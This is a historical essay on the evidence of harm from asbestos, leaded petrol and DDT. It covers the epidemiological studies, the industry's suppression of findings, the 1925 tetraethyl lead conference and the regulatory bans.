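In 1955 the epidemiologist Richard Doll published a study of 113 men who had worked for at least 20 years in the dusty parts of an asbestos factory. Eleven of them had died of lung cancer, compared with fewer than one expected at national death rates. Most British men smoked at the time, so heavier smoking could not have explained a gap that large.

Doll also concluded that the danger was shrinking, because men who had spent fewer years in the conditions before 1933 had less cancer. This was premature, since a worker who started in 1933 had breathed the dust for at most 22 years when Doll published, and many asbestos cancers take longer to appear. The American physician Irving Selikoff later made this objection to Doll's follow-up studies of the same factory, arguing that researchers needed to follow workers for at least 30 years.

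In 1960 the pathologist J. C. Wagner and two colleagues described 33 cases of mesothelioma in South Africa. All but one of the patients had probably been exposed to crocidolite, or blue asbestos, most of them in the Cape hills where companies mined it. Some had never worked in a mine but had lived near one. Wagner had no comparison group, but the tumour was so rare elsewhere that 33 cases linked to one mineral needed an explanation.

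*Epidemiology of Mesothelial Tumors in the London Area* (Newhouse and Thompson, 1965) provided the missing comparison between mesothelioma patients and other hospital patients. Of 76 patients with mesothelioma, 40 had worked with asbestos or lived with someone who did, compared with 9 of the 76 other patients. Eleven of the remaining 36 mesothelioma patients had lived within half a mile of an asbestos factory. The disease began 16 to 55 years after first exposure.

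With a delay this long, almost nobody in a position to notice the cancer connects it to asbestos. By the time a tumour appears, the worker has usually changed jobs or retired, and the doctor has no reason to ask about a factory the patient left in his twenties. In the dustiest years, lung scarring also killed many workers before they could develop cancer. Later workers breathed cleaner air and lived longer with asbestos in their lungs, which gave cancer time to develop.

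Selikoff avoided missing workers who had left the trade by starting with a union's membership list. *Mortality Experiences of Asbestos Insulation Workers 1943-1968* (Selikoff, Hammond and Churg, 1970) describes the group as all 632 men who belonged to the New York and Newark branches of the insulation workers' union at the end of 1942. The team first published results in 1964, after tracing these men to the end of 1962. Cancer of the lung or its lining had killed 45 of them, compared with between six and seven expected from national rates. Insulation workers handled asbestos only some of the time, often mixed with other materials, and breathed less dust than carders in a mill. The study therefore showed that the danger extended well beyond the factories, to a kind of work that the British rules largely did not cover.

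### What the manufacturers knew

Turner Brothers had a doctor's diagnosis of "asbestos poisoning" in Kershaw's case from 1922, two years before she died. On Bartrip's evidence, the leading British firms nevertheless behaved fairly well in 1930 and 1931, sharing their ventilation designs with the inspectors and accepting regulation with little resistance.

From the 1930s, asbestos companies tried to limit what was published about the dangers. In 1935 Sumner Simpson, president of the American manufacturer Raybestos-Manhattan, wrote to a rival firm's lawyer about whether a trade magazine should cover asbestosis: "The less said about asbestos, the better off we are." The following year a group of companies paid for animal experiments at the Saranac Laboratory in New York State, on condition that they would decide what to publish. By 1943 the laboratory's director, Leroy Gardner, had found lung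 tumours in most of a small group of mice that had breathed asbestos, though he thought a better experiment was needed to test the result. He died in 1946, and the account published in 1951 omitted the tumours. In Britain, Turner & Newall, the parent company of Turner Brothers, tried to persuade Doll not to publish his study.

This delayed the evidence on cancer and kept many workers from learning about a danger their employers already knew about. It did not hide asbestosis from governments, which had Merewether's report.

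### The bans

Britain banned blue and brown asbestos in 1985. It banned chrysotile, the white asbestos that made up most of the trade, in 1999, 101 years after Deane's report. The European Union's ban took full effect in 2005.

The United States took longer to ban asbestos. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) banned most uses in 1989, but the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, threw out most of that ban in 1991. In March 2024 the agency issued a rule banning the remaining uses of chrysotile asbestos, chiefly in chlorine production, gaskets and brakes, with deadlines ranging from months to years. In June 2025, under a new administration, it told the court that it wanted to reconsider the rule. Three weeks later it dropped that plan and kept the rule, as E&E News' *EPA upholds Biden-era asbestos ban* reported.

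The lawsuits went ahead, with chemical companies arguing that the ban went too far and a steelworkers' union and health groups arguing that it left too much out. On November 19, 2026, the Fifth Circuit dismissed all the challenges. Writing for the court, Engelhardt (2026), in *Texas Chemistry Council versus United States Environmental Protection Agency*, held that none of the challengers had properly shown that the rule harmed them or their members, so the judges did not consider whether it was lawful. He noted that another panel of the same court had recently struck down a similar EPA rule on its merits, so the ban may have survived because its opponents failed to show harm properly. Gelman (2026), in *No Standing, Asbestos Ban Stands*, points out that it is the first American asbestos ban under the federal chemicals law to survive an appeal, and that it does not address the asbestos already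 in buildings.

Asbestos will keep killing people for decades, however the courts rule. The World Health Organization estimates that exposure at work kills more than 200,000 people a year worldwide. The law firm Ogletree Deakins cites an estimate of 40,000 deaths a year in the United States. The US figure is uncertain because only about 2,500 of those deaths are from mesothelioma, which doctors can trace to asbestos fairly reliably. Most of the rest are from lung cancer, and researchers have to estimate statistically how many lung cancer deaths asbestos caused.

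### What a careful reader could have concluded

The evidence available in 1906 was Deane's description of the dust, a report of lung disease across several dusty trades, and a post-mortem on one of Murray's patients. This was too little to estimate the risk and far too little to justify a ban. But it was enough to justify ventilation, which Anderson had just praised at a large works in Lancashire and which would have been worthwhile for almost any dust. It also justified tracing the people who had worked in the carding room with Murray's patient.

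By 1918 the insurers' refusals added some evidence of harm, though less than it may seem, since the insurers could have been relying on the same general suspicion of dust. The official inquiries suggested that asbestos was not harmful, but a study of 40 people could not rule out a disease that develops slowly. A reasonable person would have thought it more likely than not that asbestos damaged the lungs, but would not have known how often.

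By 1930 there was no serious doubt that asbestos scarred the lungs. Nobody yet had grounds to predict mesothelioma, and the first reports of lung cancer in people with asbestosis came a few years later. But anyone who read Merewether's tables closely could see that spinners also fell ill, though later, and that he had not examined the men who insulated ships.

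## Leaded petrol, 1921 to 2021

Lead was a well-known poison long before oil companies began adding it to petrol in 1923, so the argument was about the dose. Doctors agreed that lead could kill the workers who made the additive, but nobody had measured how the small amounts in exhaust fumes would affect everyone else.

### Knock

A petrol engine draws fuel and air into a cylinder, compresses the mixture with a piston and lights it with a spark. Higher compression gets more work out of each gallon, but it made the petrol of the 1920s burn far too fast. This wasted energy as heat, could damage the engine and made a knocking sound that drivers usually heard on hills.

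Charles Kettering, head of research at General Motors, and his colleague Thomas Midgley, who later developed CFCs, spent years looking for an additive to stop engine knock. Iodine worked but was too scarce. In December 1921 they tried tetraethyl lead, a liquid that dissolves in petrol, and found it about forty or fifty times as effective as anything before it. About three cubic centimetres, costing roughly a penny, treated a gallon. The burnt lead fouled the spark plugs, so they added a bromine compound that carried the lead out through the exhaust.

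Kovarik's history of the additive, *Ethyl* (2005), traces knowledge of lead poisoning back to the Romans. In 1786 Benjamin Franklin remarked on how long people had known of lead's "mischievous Effect" without acting on it. The physician Alice Hamilton had found more than 500 cases of lead poisoning among workers in Illinois. In 1922 several scientists privately warned General Motors, and the US Public Health Service asked whether the additive might endanger the public. Midgley answered that General Motors had considered the matter seriously, "although no actual experimental data has been taken". Sales began on 1 February 1923.

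### The poisonings of 1924

The first disaster happened in the factories that made tetraethyl lead, where workers had to open the reaction vessels between stages and breathed the concentrated vapour. By the autumn of 1924 men had died at the General Motors plant in Dayton, Ohio, and at a New Jersey plant run by the chemical company du Pont. Du Pont engineers then visited a new plant at Standard Oil's Bayway refinery, also in New Jersey, and judged its precautions "grossly inadequate".

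In late October five Bayway workers died within about a week, and dozens more fell ill. Some snatched at imaginary insects or became so violent that hospital staff put them in straitjackets. A Standard Oil supervisor suggested the workers had worked too hard. Midgley told reporters that the victims had ignored instructions, and poured what he said was the additive over his hands. Kovarik (1994), in *The Ethyl conflict & the media*, suspects the liquid was harmless glycerine. New York City, Philadelphia and New Jersey banned leaded petrol.

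The deaths were weak evidence of the risk to motorists, because petrol contained only about one part of the additive in 1,300. Yandell Henderson, a Yale physiologist who had worked on war gases and car exhaust, at first believed that cars would carry the undiluted liquid in a second tank, and he told newspapers that one faulty car could cause mania along Fifth Avenue. He corrected himself within days. By April 1925 he was predicting instead that breathing fine lead dust from cars every day would cause chronic poisoning on a large scale. He thought the poisoning would develop so gradually that nearly everyone would be using leaded petrol before the public or the government noticed.

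In February 1925, Henderson had written from Yale University to press the Surgeon General, Hugh Cumming, to set up an inquiry. On 5 May the Ethyl Gasoline Corporation, which General Motors and Standard Oil had formed to sell the additive, suspended sales. By then motorists had bought about 300 million gallons of leaded petrol. Cumming, who had no legal power to ban it, invited the companies, health officials, scientists and trade unions to Washington.

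### The conference of 20 May 1925

The US Public Health Service's *Proceedings of a Conference* (1925) records the debate verbatim. Kettering argued that the country was burning 12 billion gallons of petrol a year and needed engines that used less. Frank Howard of Standard Oil called the lead additive an "apparent gift of God" that might let a gallon go 50% further. He said that giving it up because of fears, without proof, would be an unheard-of blunder. Grace Burnham of the Workers' Health Bureau replied that it had been no gift of God to the 11 men it had killed.

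The companies also had some evidence. Detroit's health commissioner had questioned 170 men who had handled leaded petrol or the concentrated additive for 11 months on average, and found no illness that he could attribute to either. Health officers in 11 Ohio cities reported no injuries. Henderson answered that hardly any ordinary doctor would recognise mild poisoning from inhaled lead. In Danbury, Connecticut, mercury had made hatters' hands shake so badly that they could not lift a glass of water, and local doctors still missed the cause. Henderson's point was strong. British doctors had been just as confident in 1856 in their mistaken belief that vaccination could not transmit syphilis.

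Henderson then used his measurements of carbon monoxide in New York's streets to estimate that someone breathing that air for ten hours would inhale about half a milligram of lead. According to one toxicologist, a milligram a day would almost certainly cause distinct poisoning. Printers and painters already had lead in their bodies from their work, so a little more might make many of them ill.

Two Harvard doctors made the case more cautiously. Joseph Aub calculated that adding lead to all the country's petrol would scatter about 50,000 tons of lead a year. He wasn't certain that this would poison anyone, but he wanted a thorough investigation before sales resumed. David Edsall, dean of Harvard's school of public health, said that for every worker with recognisable lead poisoning, many more had anaemia or vague ill health that doctors tended to overlook. He gave almost no weight to reports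 that nobody had been sick. He added that a factory could control its dust, but nobody could supervise every garage and driver.

An official from Pennsylvania objected that lead was already in paint and batteries, and nobody proposed to ban those. This was a fair challenge to anyone who wanted to ban every use of lead, but it didn't answer Edsall's argument. Governments were already restricting lead paint for the reason he gave, having found no way to make house painters work safely.

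Most of the disagreement was about what to do while the facts were unknown. Robert Kehoe, a Cincinnati physiologist who looked after the health of the Dayton workers, promised that the company would stop selling leaded petrol at once if anyone showed an actual danger to the public. Until then, he said, nobody should discard such a useful material on the basis of opinions. Haven Emerson, a professor of public health at Columbia, wanted makers of possibly dangerous chemicals to prove them harmless "beyond doubt" before selling them. Emerson's standard was too strict, since almost nothing could meet it. Kehoe's rule was worse in this case because lead accumulates in the body and harms people slowly, so millions would have been exposed before anyone could prove the harm.

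Emerson and New York State's health commissioner proposed stopping sales until a committee had reported. Howard objected strenuously to the conference taking this step. In its final resolution, the conference asked Cumming to appoint seven experts and praised the company's own decision to suspend sales as wise. It also said that public money alone should fund the investigation.

### The search for a substitute

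A month before the conference, Midgley had told the American Chemical Society that tetraethyl lead was "the only material available" that could prevent knock. Kovarik describes this claim as the companies' main defence in Washington too. The transcript only partly supports that description. Kettering told the conference that alcohols and benzol (benzene, a liquid made from coal) also allowed high compression without knock, and he complained that other additives were scarce. Howard volunteered that benzol blends had made up 70% of the motor fuel sold in Baltimore in 1923.

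The companies' researchers knew a good deal about ethanol, or ordinary alcohol. Blending 10 to 20% of it into petrol prevented knock about as well as lead did. Midgley wrote in 1922 that alcohol's effect was well known and that other countries used it widely as a motor fuel. In an internal memo that year he called it "the fuel of the future". According to an internal du Pont history from 1936, one reason for developing tetraethyl lead was to get high-compression engines on the road, so that they could run on alcohol when oil ran out.

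Midgley's statement was therefore false, and he knew enough to realise it. He could truthfully have said that nothing else was so cheap in such a small dose. Blending even 10% ethanol into all the country's petrol would have taken more than a billion gallons of ethanol a year, and Howard reminded the conference that benzol was a cumulative poison. Hamilton exaggerated in the other direction when she told Kettering during a break that there were thousands of better things to put in petrol. He offered to double her salary if she could name one, and she replied that she wouldn't work for him.

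Leaded petrol was probably chosen over ethanol because it promised more profit. Midgley had estimated in 1923 that it could earn about $36 million a year from a fifth of the market, whereas anyone with a still could make ethanol.

### The study of 252 men

The seven experts, including Edsall, had about seven months. Government doctors did the fieldwork in the autumn of 1925, mostly in Dayton and Cincinnati, where some garages still had the additive. The US Public Health Service's *The Use of Tetraethyl Lead Gasoline in Its Relation to Public Health* (1926) describes their methods.

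The study was unusually careful for 1925. The doctors examined 252 men. Seventy-seven drove cars that ran on leaded petrol, and 57 worked with it in garages, at filling stations or on delivery trucks. Another 57 did similar jobs with ordinary petrol. The remaining 61 worked in two factories with dangerous amounts of lead dust and were included to check that the tests could detect lead. The doctors measured lead in the men's faeces and looked for stippled red blood cells, whose dark specks can be a sign of lead absorption. Each man had a random number, so that only the doctor who took his work history knew what he had been exposed to.

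The tests found clear signs of poisoning in the factory workers, so they were able to detect it. They found none in the men exposed to leaded petrol, typically for about two years. Drivers using leaded petrol excreted about the same amount of lead as those using ordinary petrol. Lead did accumulate in the garages. Dust from one that used leaded petrol contained 0.3% to 2.3% lead, compared with about 0.1% or 0.2% in one that did not. Even the highest figure was far below the 10% that Henderson had told the conference to expect.

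The study provided little evidence about his forecast for the wider public. All the subjects were adult men. Leaded petrol had never exceeded 5% of sales in either city, so nobody had breathed the air of a place where every car used it. The investigators also acknowledged that men made ill by the work might have quit, a problem that had also affected Merewether's survey of asbestos workers. They tried to correct for this by asking each man in confidence about any injuries he had heard of.

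The committee had a rough estimate of street exposure from one of its members, Reid Hunt of Harvard. According to Kovarik, Hunt based it on a company test in which about 70% of the lead seemed to have stayed in the engine. That result should have raised doubts, because Kettering had told the conference that the bromine compound was added to carry lead out of the engine. When independent researchers measured street air in the 1960s, they found much more lead than Hunt had estimated.

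In January 1926 the committee reported that there were "at present no good grounds" for prohibiting leaded petrol, provided that regulations controlled its distribution and use (Howell, Chesley and colleagues, 1926). It acknowledged that it had studied few men, and only for a short time. It warned that widespread use might create very different conditions, and that even slight storage of lead in the body might eventually cause chronic diseases "of a less obvious character". It said the investigation "must not be allowed to lapse" and asked for government funds to continue it.

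The government then drafted rules for the states to adopt. *Regulations Proposed Following the Tetra-Ethyl Lead Investigation* covered factories, mixing stations, distribution and garages, and required regular blood tests for workers who made the additive. The long-term study of the public never took place. In 1959 the makers asked to raise the maximum dose from three cubic centimetres per gallon to four. A new government committee approved the increase, although it regretted that nobody had done the research requested in 1926.

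### Kehoe's laboratory

Most of the research for the next forty years came from Kehoe. He was a professor at the University of Cincinnati, director of a laboratory there named after Kettering, and medical director of the Ethyl company. He argued that people had always absorbed lead from food and water, that the body excreted it as fast as it came in, and that it did no harm below a certain level. To find that level he gave volunteers measured amounts of lead for months or years. He arrived at 80 micrograms per decilitre of blood for adults and 60 for children, the levels at which doctors could see symptoms.

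At the 1925 conference, Kehoe reported lead in the excreta of men from Columbus, Ohio, where leaded petrol had never been on sale. Edsall and Aub thought he must have made a mistake, because their own measurements showed no lead in normal people. But the government's chemists soon found small amounts in staff at their own laboratory in Washington. Kehoe was right that lead was common in people with no known exposure, but wrong to infer that it was natural and therefore safe.

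His position was hard to refute because everyone carried some lead, so researchers had no unexposed people for comparison. A threshold based on visible symptoms by definition excluded the vague ill health that had worried Edsall. His rule also required critics to produce evidence of harm, while the industry paid for nearly all the research and influenced what was published. A Public Health Service official later called it extremely unusual for a single small group to do all the research on a medical question.

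Independent researchers could also face pressure. In 1943 the physician Randolph Byers reported behaviour problems in 20 children who had had lead poisoning. Kovarik writes that lead industry officials offered to fund Byers's work and threatened to sue when he refused. Kehoe's failure to find harm was weak evidence of safety, since hardly anyone else was able to look for it, though this doesn't show that he falsified anything.

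### Patterson and Needleman

The challenge came from Clair Patterson, a geochemist at the California Institute of Technology. He was measuring lead in meteorites to determine the age of the Earth, but lead from the air, his equipment and his hair kept contaminating his samples. Once he had learned to exclude it, he saw that earlier scientists had mistaken modern contamination for the natural level of lead.

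In 1965 Patterson reported that the air of the northern hemisphere contained about 1,000 times as much lead as it would naturally. Kehoe, who reviewed the paper for the journal, called Patterson "woefully ignorant" but recommended publication so that others could demolish the argument. Polar ice and ocean sediments were later found to contain far more lead in recent layers than in those from before the industrial revolution, which supported Patterson. His measurements refuted the argument that typical lead levels were natural. He was convinced that those levels also made people ill, but his measurements did not show this.

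Herbert Needleman, a child psychiatrist, found evidence of harm. Blood mainly reflects recent exposure, but teeth store lead for years, so he and his colleagues collected milk teeth from more than 2,000 schoolchildren in two towns near Boston. In 1979 they published a comparison of 58 children with high lead levels and 100 with low levels, none of whom had obvious lead poisoning. The high-lead group scored about four points lower on an IQ test after adjustment for family background. Teachers, who did not know the children's lead levels, also reported more problems such as distractibility in children whose teeth contained more lead.

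A study like this can't fully rule out other causes, because children with more lead also tend to be poorer. But the teachers' ratings worsened steadily as lead increased, and researchers in other countries found similar effects. A scientist who worked with the lead industry accused Needleman of manipulating his data. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) reviewed the work and accepted it as a pioneering study.

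### The end of leaded petrol

American regulators had started to remove lead from petrol before Needleman published, partly because lead ruins catalytic converters. Car makers planned to use the converters to meet the Clean Air Act of 1970, which required deep cuts in other exhaust pollutants. New cars began to need unleaded petrol in the mid-1970s.

The EPA also ordered refiners to cut the average amount of lead in all their petrol. Ethyl sued, and in 1974 a panel of federal judges threw out the rules as arbitrary. The full court reversed that decision in 1976, holding that the law allowed the agency to act as a precaution, without proof of actual harm. This was the opposite of the rule Kehoe had proposed half a century earlier. By 1986 the permitted amount had fallen from over two grams per gallon to a tenth of a gram.

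The average lead level in young American children's blood fell from 16.5 micrograms per decilitre in the mid-1970s to 3.6 by 1996. Petrol does not account for the whole decline, because manufacturers were also removing lead from food cans and paint. But similar falls followed the removal of leaded petrol in many other countries. The United States ended sales of leaded petrol for road vehicles in 1996. Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped in July 2021. Some small aircraft still use leaded fuel.

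In 2022 the sociologist Michael McFarland and two colleagues estimated that Americans alive in 2015 had lost 824 million IQ points to lead, or about 2.6 points each, with an average loss of nearly six points among people born in the late 1960s. These figures depend on some large assumptions. National blood surveys began only in 1976, so the researchers inferred earlier blood lead levels from the amount of leaded petrol the country had burned. They converted blood lead into IQ points using earlier studies of children, and assumed that lead had caused the whole IQ difference those studies found. They also counted lead from every source, including paint and water pipes, so the total is a rough estimate of the loss from all lead, to which petrol was a major contributor.

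### The forecasts of 1925 in hindsight

Henderson was right on the most important point, that leaded petrol would come into almost universal use and raise lead levels across a whole population, with hardly anyone noticing the effects for decades. In the mid-1970s the average American child's blood lead was far below Kehoe's threshold of 60 micrograms, but above the 10 that health authorities came to consider a cause for concern in the 1990s. Edsall was also right that most of the harm would be of a kind doctors overlook. Aub's figure of 50,000 tons of lead a year was too low, because Americans came to drive so much more. At the peak in 1973, the country's petrol contained about 200,000 tons.

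Henderson overestimated how much lead people would inhale. A government survey of three American cities in the early 1960s found that lead in the air peaked at about 25 micrograms per cubic metre, in heavy traffic. Someone breathing that air for ten hours would inhale roughly a tenth of a milligram, a fifth of what Henderson had calculated. He expected recognisable lead poisoning among adults, above all in garages, but the main harm proved to be a small loss of intelligence in children. The companies' forecasts were also wrong. The oil shortage they had cited did not arrive, because prospectors found large new fields in the late 1920s. Midgley had told reporters that the dust would wash away, but lead from petrol is still in city soils.

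Nobody in 1925 could have predicted the loss of IQ. Doctors knew that lead could poison children, and in 1904 an eye specialist in Brisbane, Australia, had traced cases to lead paint on verandas. But detecting a difference of a few IQ points required large groups of children, reliable tests and a way of measuring past exposure, and researchers had none of these for lead until much later. The committee did, however, write in 1926 that "the exact methods now available" should make it possible to monitor the effects of wider use on the public closely, and its investigators had just used those methods on 252 men in a single autumn.

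## Pesticides: DDT and neonicotinoids

DDT, a synthetic insecticide, came out of the Second World War with a far better reputation than tetraethyl lead ever had. In Naples in the winter of 1943–44, Allied health teams dusted more than a million people with insecticide powder, much of it DDT, to kill the lice that carry typhus, and saw no obvious harm. DDT was cheap, and one spraying could kill insects for months. American civilians could buy it from the late summer of 1945.

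### The biologists' cautions of 1945

By then government biologists had sprayed DDT over forests to see whether it harmed wildlife. The US Fish and Wildlife Service (1945) published their first results on 22 August. One or two pounds per acre had no immediate effect on birds. After a spray of five pounds per acre, the biologists found dead and dying birds within two days, and few birds remained in the area for the next month. Fish were much more sensitive. When a spray of half a pound per acre drifted off a New Jersey beach into the bay, more than 75,000 young fish washed up dead. Clarence Cottam, the service's director of wildlife research, praised DDT as an outstanding scientific achievement but warned that nearly everything known about it came from single sprayings.

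The following year Cottam and Higgins (1946), in *DDT*, advised people to spray only where they needed to, and to use less than two pounds per acre around birds and no more than a fifth of a pound per acre around fish. They expected the greatest damage on farmland, where spraying would be heavy and widespread and where most game birds fed. People could have followed this modest warning with little difficulty, since a fifth of a pound per acre was enough to control mosquitoes.

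In one experiment, the biologists sprayed 17 nests containing eggs at the five-pound rate, left 17 others unsprayed and saw no harm to hatching. The result was falsely reassuring, because spraying eggs that had already been laid could not reveal the damage DDT does earlier, through the mother's diet.

### The Long Island lawsuit

In the spring of 1957, dozens of planes sprayed Long Island, New York, to eradicate the gypsy moth, whose caterpillars strip trees of their leaves. Literary Hub's *How a Group of Concerned Citizens Sued the Government for Poisoning Them* describes a woman in Brookville who counted fourteen passes over her home.

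Residents had asked a federal court on 8 May to stop the spraying. They included Robert Cushman Murphy, a well-known ornithologist, and Marjorie Spock and Mary Richards, who grew food without synthetic chemicals. Byers (1957), in *Murphy v. Benson*, listed supporting statements from a doctor, a pharmacologist and the conservation chairman of a rod and gun club, but refused to halt the programme. Bruchhausen, in *Murphy v. Benson*, ruled against the residents after a trial in 1958. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 1960, and Douglas, in *Murphy v. Butler*, dissented because he thought the issues were of great public importance.

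The lawsuit failed to protect anyone's garden, but it gathered evidence that would otherwise have stayed scattered. According to *Long Island Women Preserving Nature and the Environment*, the two women who started it also helped Rachel Carson research *Silent Spring*.

### Four claims in *Silent Spring*

Carson was a biologist who had edited the Fish and Wildlife Service's publications. According to American Heritage's *Deadly Dust*, what she read there about DDT disturbed her. *Silent Spring*, published in 1962, attacked the careless use of many pesticides, though she wrote, "It is not my contention that chemical insecticides must never be used." Of four claims she made about DDT, some have held up better than others.

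Carson's evidence that DDT killed birds was strong. Towns sprayed elm trees against the beetles that spread Dutch elm disease, earthworms fed on the fallen leaves, and robins died after eating the worms. She also argued that DDT stopped birds from breeding, citing experiments in which quail laid normal numbers of fertile eggs but few hatched. Both points were right, though nobody yet knew that DDT thinned eggshells. Her opening fable, about a town where no birds sing, suggested a wider loss than occurred. Species that eat fish or other birds declined most.

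Rachel Carson described how pesticides built up in the food chain at Clear Lake in California, where officials had used DDD, a close relative of DDT, against gnats. The water contained about 0.02 parts per million, while the fat of grebes, which ate the lake's fish, contained 1,600. A colony of about 1,000 pairs of grebes shrank to about 30. DDT and its relatives build up this way because they last for years and dissolve in fat, so each predator retains much of what its prey had stored. Later research confirmed this part of her case. *Pesticides and the Reproduction of Birds* (Scientific American, 1970) reported that concentrations could rise a thousandfold or more between the bottom of a food chain and the top.

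She was also right that heavy spraying breeds resistant insects, including the mosquitoes that carry malaria, but this was already happening when she wrote. Sports Illustrated's *The Deadly Spray* (1960) had reported two years earlier that insects were developing immunity to DDT and that manufacturers were responding with stronger poisons.

Carson's claim about human cancer was her weakest. She relied on liver tumours in rats and the opinion of a scientist at the National Cancer Institute. ecancer's *IARC evaluates carcinogenic status of DDT, lindane and 2,4-D* reports that in 2015, 26 experts convened by IARC, the World Health Organization's cancer agency, classed DDT as probably carcinogenic. They had sufficient evidence in animals and limited evidence in people, from studies linking DDT to non-Hodgkin lymphoma and cancers of the liver and testicles. The category reflects the strength of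 the evidence, not the number of cases. Carson may therefore have been right that DDT can cause cancer, but nobody has shown that it caused a large share of human cancers.

### Thin eggshells

The best evidence against DDT came after Carson's death in 1964, starting with broken eggs. *Decrease in Eggshell Weight in Certain Birds of Prey* (Ratcliffe, 1967) compared British nest records from before and after about 1950.

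| Species | Nests with broken eggs, earlier period | Nests with broken eggs, later period |
|---|---|---|
| Peregrine falcon | 3 of 109 (1904–50) | 47 of 168 (1951–66) |
| Golden eagle | 2 of 35 (1936–50) | 12 of 48 (1951–63) |
| Sparrowhawk | 1 of 24 (1943–50) | 8 of 27 (1951–60) |

Ratcliffe then weighed the shells of old eggs in museums and private collections, allowing for the size of each egg. His 1970 follow-up, *Changes attributable to pesticides in egg breakage frequency and eggshell thickness*, reported that relative shell weight had fallen by 19% in peregrines, 17% in sparrowhawks and 10% in golden eagles. In peregrines and sparrowhawks, the change began in 1946–47, just as DDT came into general use.

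Eggshells had also thinned in the United States. Hickey and Anderson (1968), in *Chlorinated hydrocarbons and eggshell changes in raptorial and fish-eating birds*, found that the shells of three American species with collapsing populations had become at least 19% thinner, beginning in 1947. Among herring gull eggs collected from five states, they found thinner shells where the eggs contained more residues of DDT and related chemicals. This made coincidence much less likely, because any other explanation had to account for both the date and the pattern among the gulls.

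Correlations could not prove that DDT was the cause, so researchers fed it to captive birds. They mainly suspected DDE, which forms as DDT breaks down. In *Marked DDE Impairment of Mallard Reproduction in Controlled Studies*, Heath, Spann and Kreitzer (1969) reported that mallards given feed containing 10 or 40 parts per million of DDE laid eggs with thinner shells. More of the eggs cracked, and more embryos died. In *Dieldrin and DDT*, Porter and Wiemeyer (1969) reproduced the breeding failures of wild birds of prey in captive American kestrels, but they fed the birds both insecticides and so could not tell which one caused the failures. In *DDE thins eggshells and lowers reproductive success of captive black ducks*, Longcore, Samson and Whittendale (1971) tested DDE alone. With 10 parts per million in the feed, 10% of the eggs cracked, and with 30 parts per million, 21% did, compared with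 2% among untreated ducks.

Even these trials understated the damage, because most researchers hatched the eggs in incubators. EPA's *DDT* (1975), a review that Congress had requested, describes a later trial in which black ducks sat on their own eggs. About 19% of the eggs from ducks fed DDE hatched, compared with 86% of those from the other ducks.

Researchers still had to check whether findings from captive birds held in the wild. Lincer (1975), in *DDE-induced eggshell-thinning in the American kestrel*, measured how much a given amount of DDE in the egg thinned the shells of captive kestrels. The relationship was the same among wild kestrels near Ithaca, New York.

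Some objections to parts of this work were reasonable. The magazine Reason points out that an early experiment on quail was misleading because the birds' diet was low in calcium, and that DDT barely affected chickens' eggs. But it calls Lincer's study the most persuasive of the feeding experiments. The EPA's reviewers also accepted that chickens were resistant. They attributed this to DDE blocking an enzyme in ducks but not in chickens. The enzyme appears to move calcium from the blood into the forming shell. Sensitivity varied just as much among wild birds. Brown pelicans' shells were 15% thinner when their eggs held 4 or 5 parts per million of DDE, while herring gulls' shells were only 11% thinner at 80 parts per million.

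The recovery of pelicans provided further evidence that DDE harmed their breeding. On Anacapa and the Coronados, islands off southern California and northern Mexico, at most five pelican chicks hatched from 1,272 nesting attempts in 1969. In 1974, after DDE levels in the fish they ate had dropped, about 1,200 hatched on Anacapa alone. The recovery is weaker evidence that the ban on spraying helped, because much of the contamination there had come from a DDT factory that stopped using the Los Angeles sewers in 1971. In Britain, thin eggshells only partly explain the decline of peregrines. Their numbers crashed in the mid-1950s, some years after shells had thinned, when farmers began treating seed with dieldrin and similar insecticides that killed adult birds outright.

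### The ban of 1972

American use of DDT was already falling before the 1972 ban. EPA's *DDT Ban Takes Effect* (1972) reports that it fell from nearly 80 million pounds in 1959 to about 13 million in 1971, most of it used on cotton, and attributes the fall partly to resistant insects and better alternatives.

After seven months of EPA hearings, the hearing examiner, Edmund Sweeney, recommended in April 1972 that nearly all uses of DDT continue. He concluded that DDT was not a cancer hazard to people and that the disputed uses did not harm wildlife. In June the agency's head, William Ruckelshaus, overruled him and cancelled almost every use from the end of the year.

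Sweeney, the judge who heard the evidence on DDT, wrote a 173-page opinion, and the passages quoted in *Ruckelshaus, Sweeney and DDT* (Easter, 2020) are more mixed than its admirers suggest. Defenders of DDT often say that a politician ignored this impartial judge. Easter, who tracked down the opinion, strongly supports the ban. Sweeney found that DDT passes through food chains and can harm useful animals, but he thought its value to farmers outweighed the damage. He also objected that nobody had shown DDT to be the only factor in the decline of birds. That test was too strict, because a chemical can do serious harm without being the sole cause.

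A federal appeals court upheld the DDT ban in *Environmental Defense Fund, Inc., et al., Petitioners, v. Environmental Protection Agency* (Wilkey, 1973). Wilkey noted that Sweeney was a specialist in coal mine accidents with no particular expertise in the subject. He also wrote that the evidence might have supported the opposite decision, and that the court was not deciding whether it would have banned DDT itself.

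The disagreement in 1972 was therefore partly about how much harm to wildlife cheaper cotton could justify. The ban's economic cost proved small. Easter cites an EPA estimate that it cost cotton producers $7.75 million a year nationally and each consumer about two cents. The ban also put farm workers at greater risk, because the main substitutes, organophosphates, break down faster than DDT but are more poisonous to anyone who handles them carelessly. Ruckelshaus delayed the ban by six months partly so that officials could train farmers.

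### The malaria charge

Carson's critics have blamed her and the ban for millions of malaria deaths. The 1972 order applied only within the United States, where it exempted public health uses, and it allowed manufacturers to keep exporting DDT. Ruckelshaus repeated an earlier promise that the agency would not presume to regulate "the felt necessities of other countries".

The best-known example, the malaria epidemic in Ceylon (now Sri Lanka), also came more than three years before the American order. Ceylon had reduced malaria to 17 recorded cases by 1963 and then stopped spraying. By 1968–69 it had at least half a million cases. The country resumed spraying DDT, but its mosquitoes became increasingly resistant, and in the 1970s it switched to another insecticide. India went on making and spraying DDT for decades. The Stockholm Convention of 2001, an international treaty on long-lasting pollutants,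 still lets countries use DDT against insects that carry disease.

A narrower version of the charge has some merit. Some decisions to stop using DDT, or not to fund it, probably led to deaths, though neither Carson nor the American ban required those decisions. South Africa replaced DDT with other insecticides in 1996, partly for environmental reasons. A mosquito resistant to the replacements then returned, and the country recorded more than 60,000 malaria cases in 2000, several times as many as in 1995. Cases fell after it brought back DDT and introduced a better drug. Some aid donors were also reluctant to pay for DDT.

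Easter claims the opposite, that the ban may have saved millions of lives by slowing the spread of DDT resistance in mosquitoes. Heavy crop spraying did breed resistant mosquitoes in some countries. But American cotton fields were far from most of the world's malaria, so the claim depends on how much other countries cut their own crop spraying because of the American ban, and Easter gives no evidence of that.

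### The cranberries of 1959

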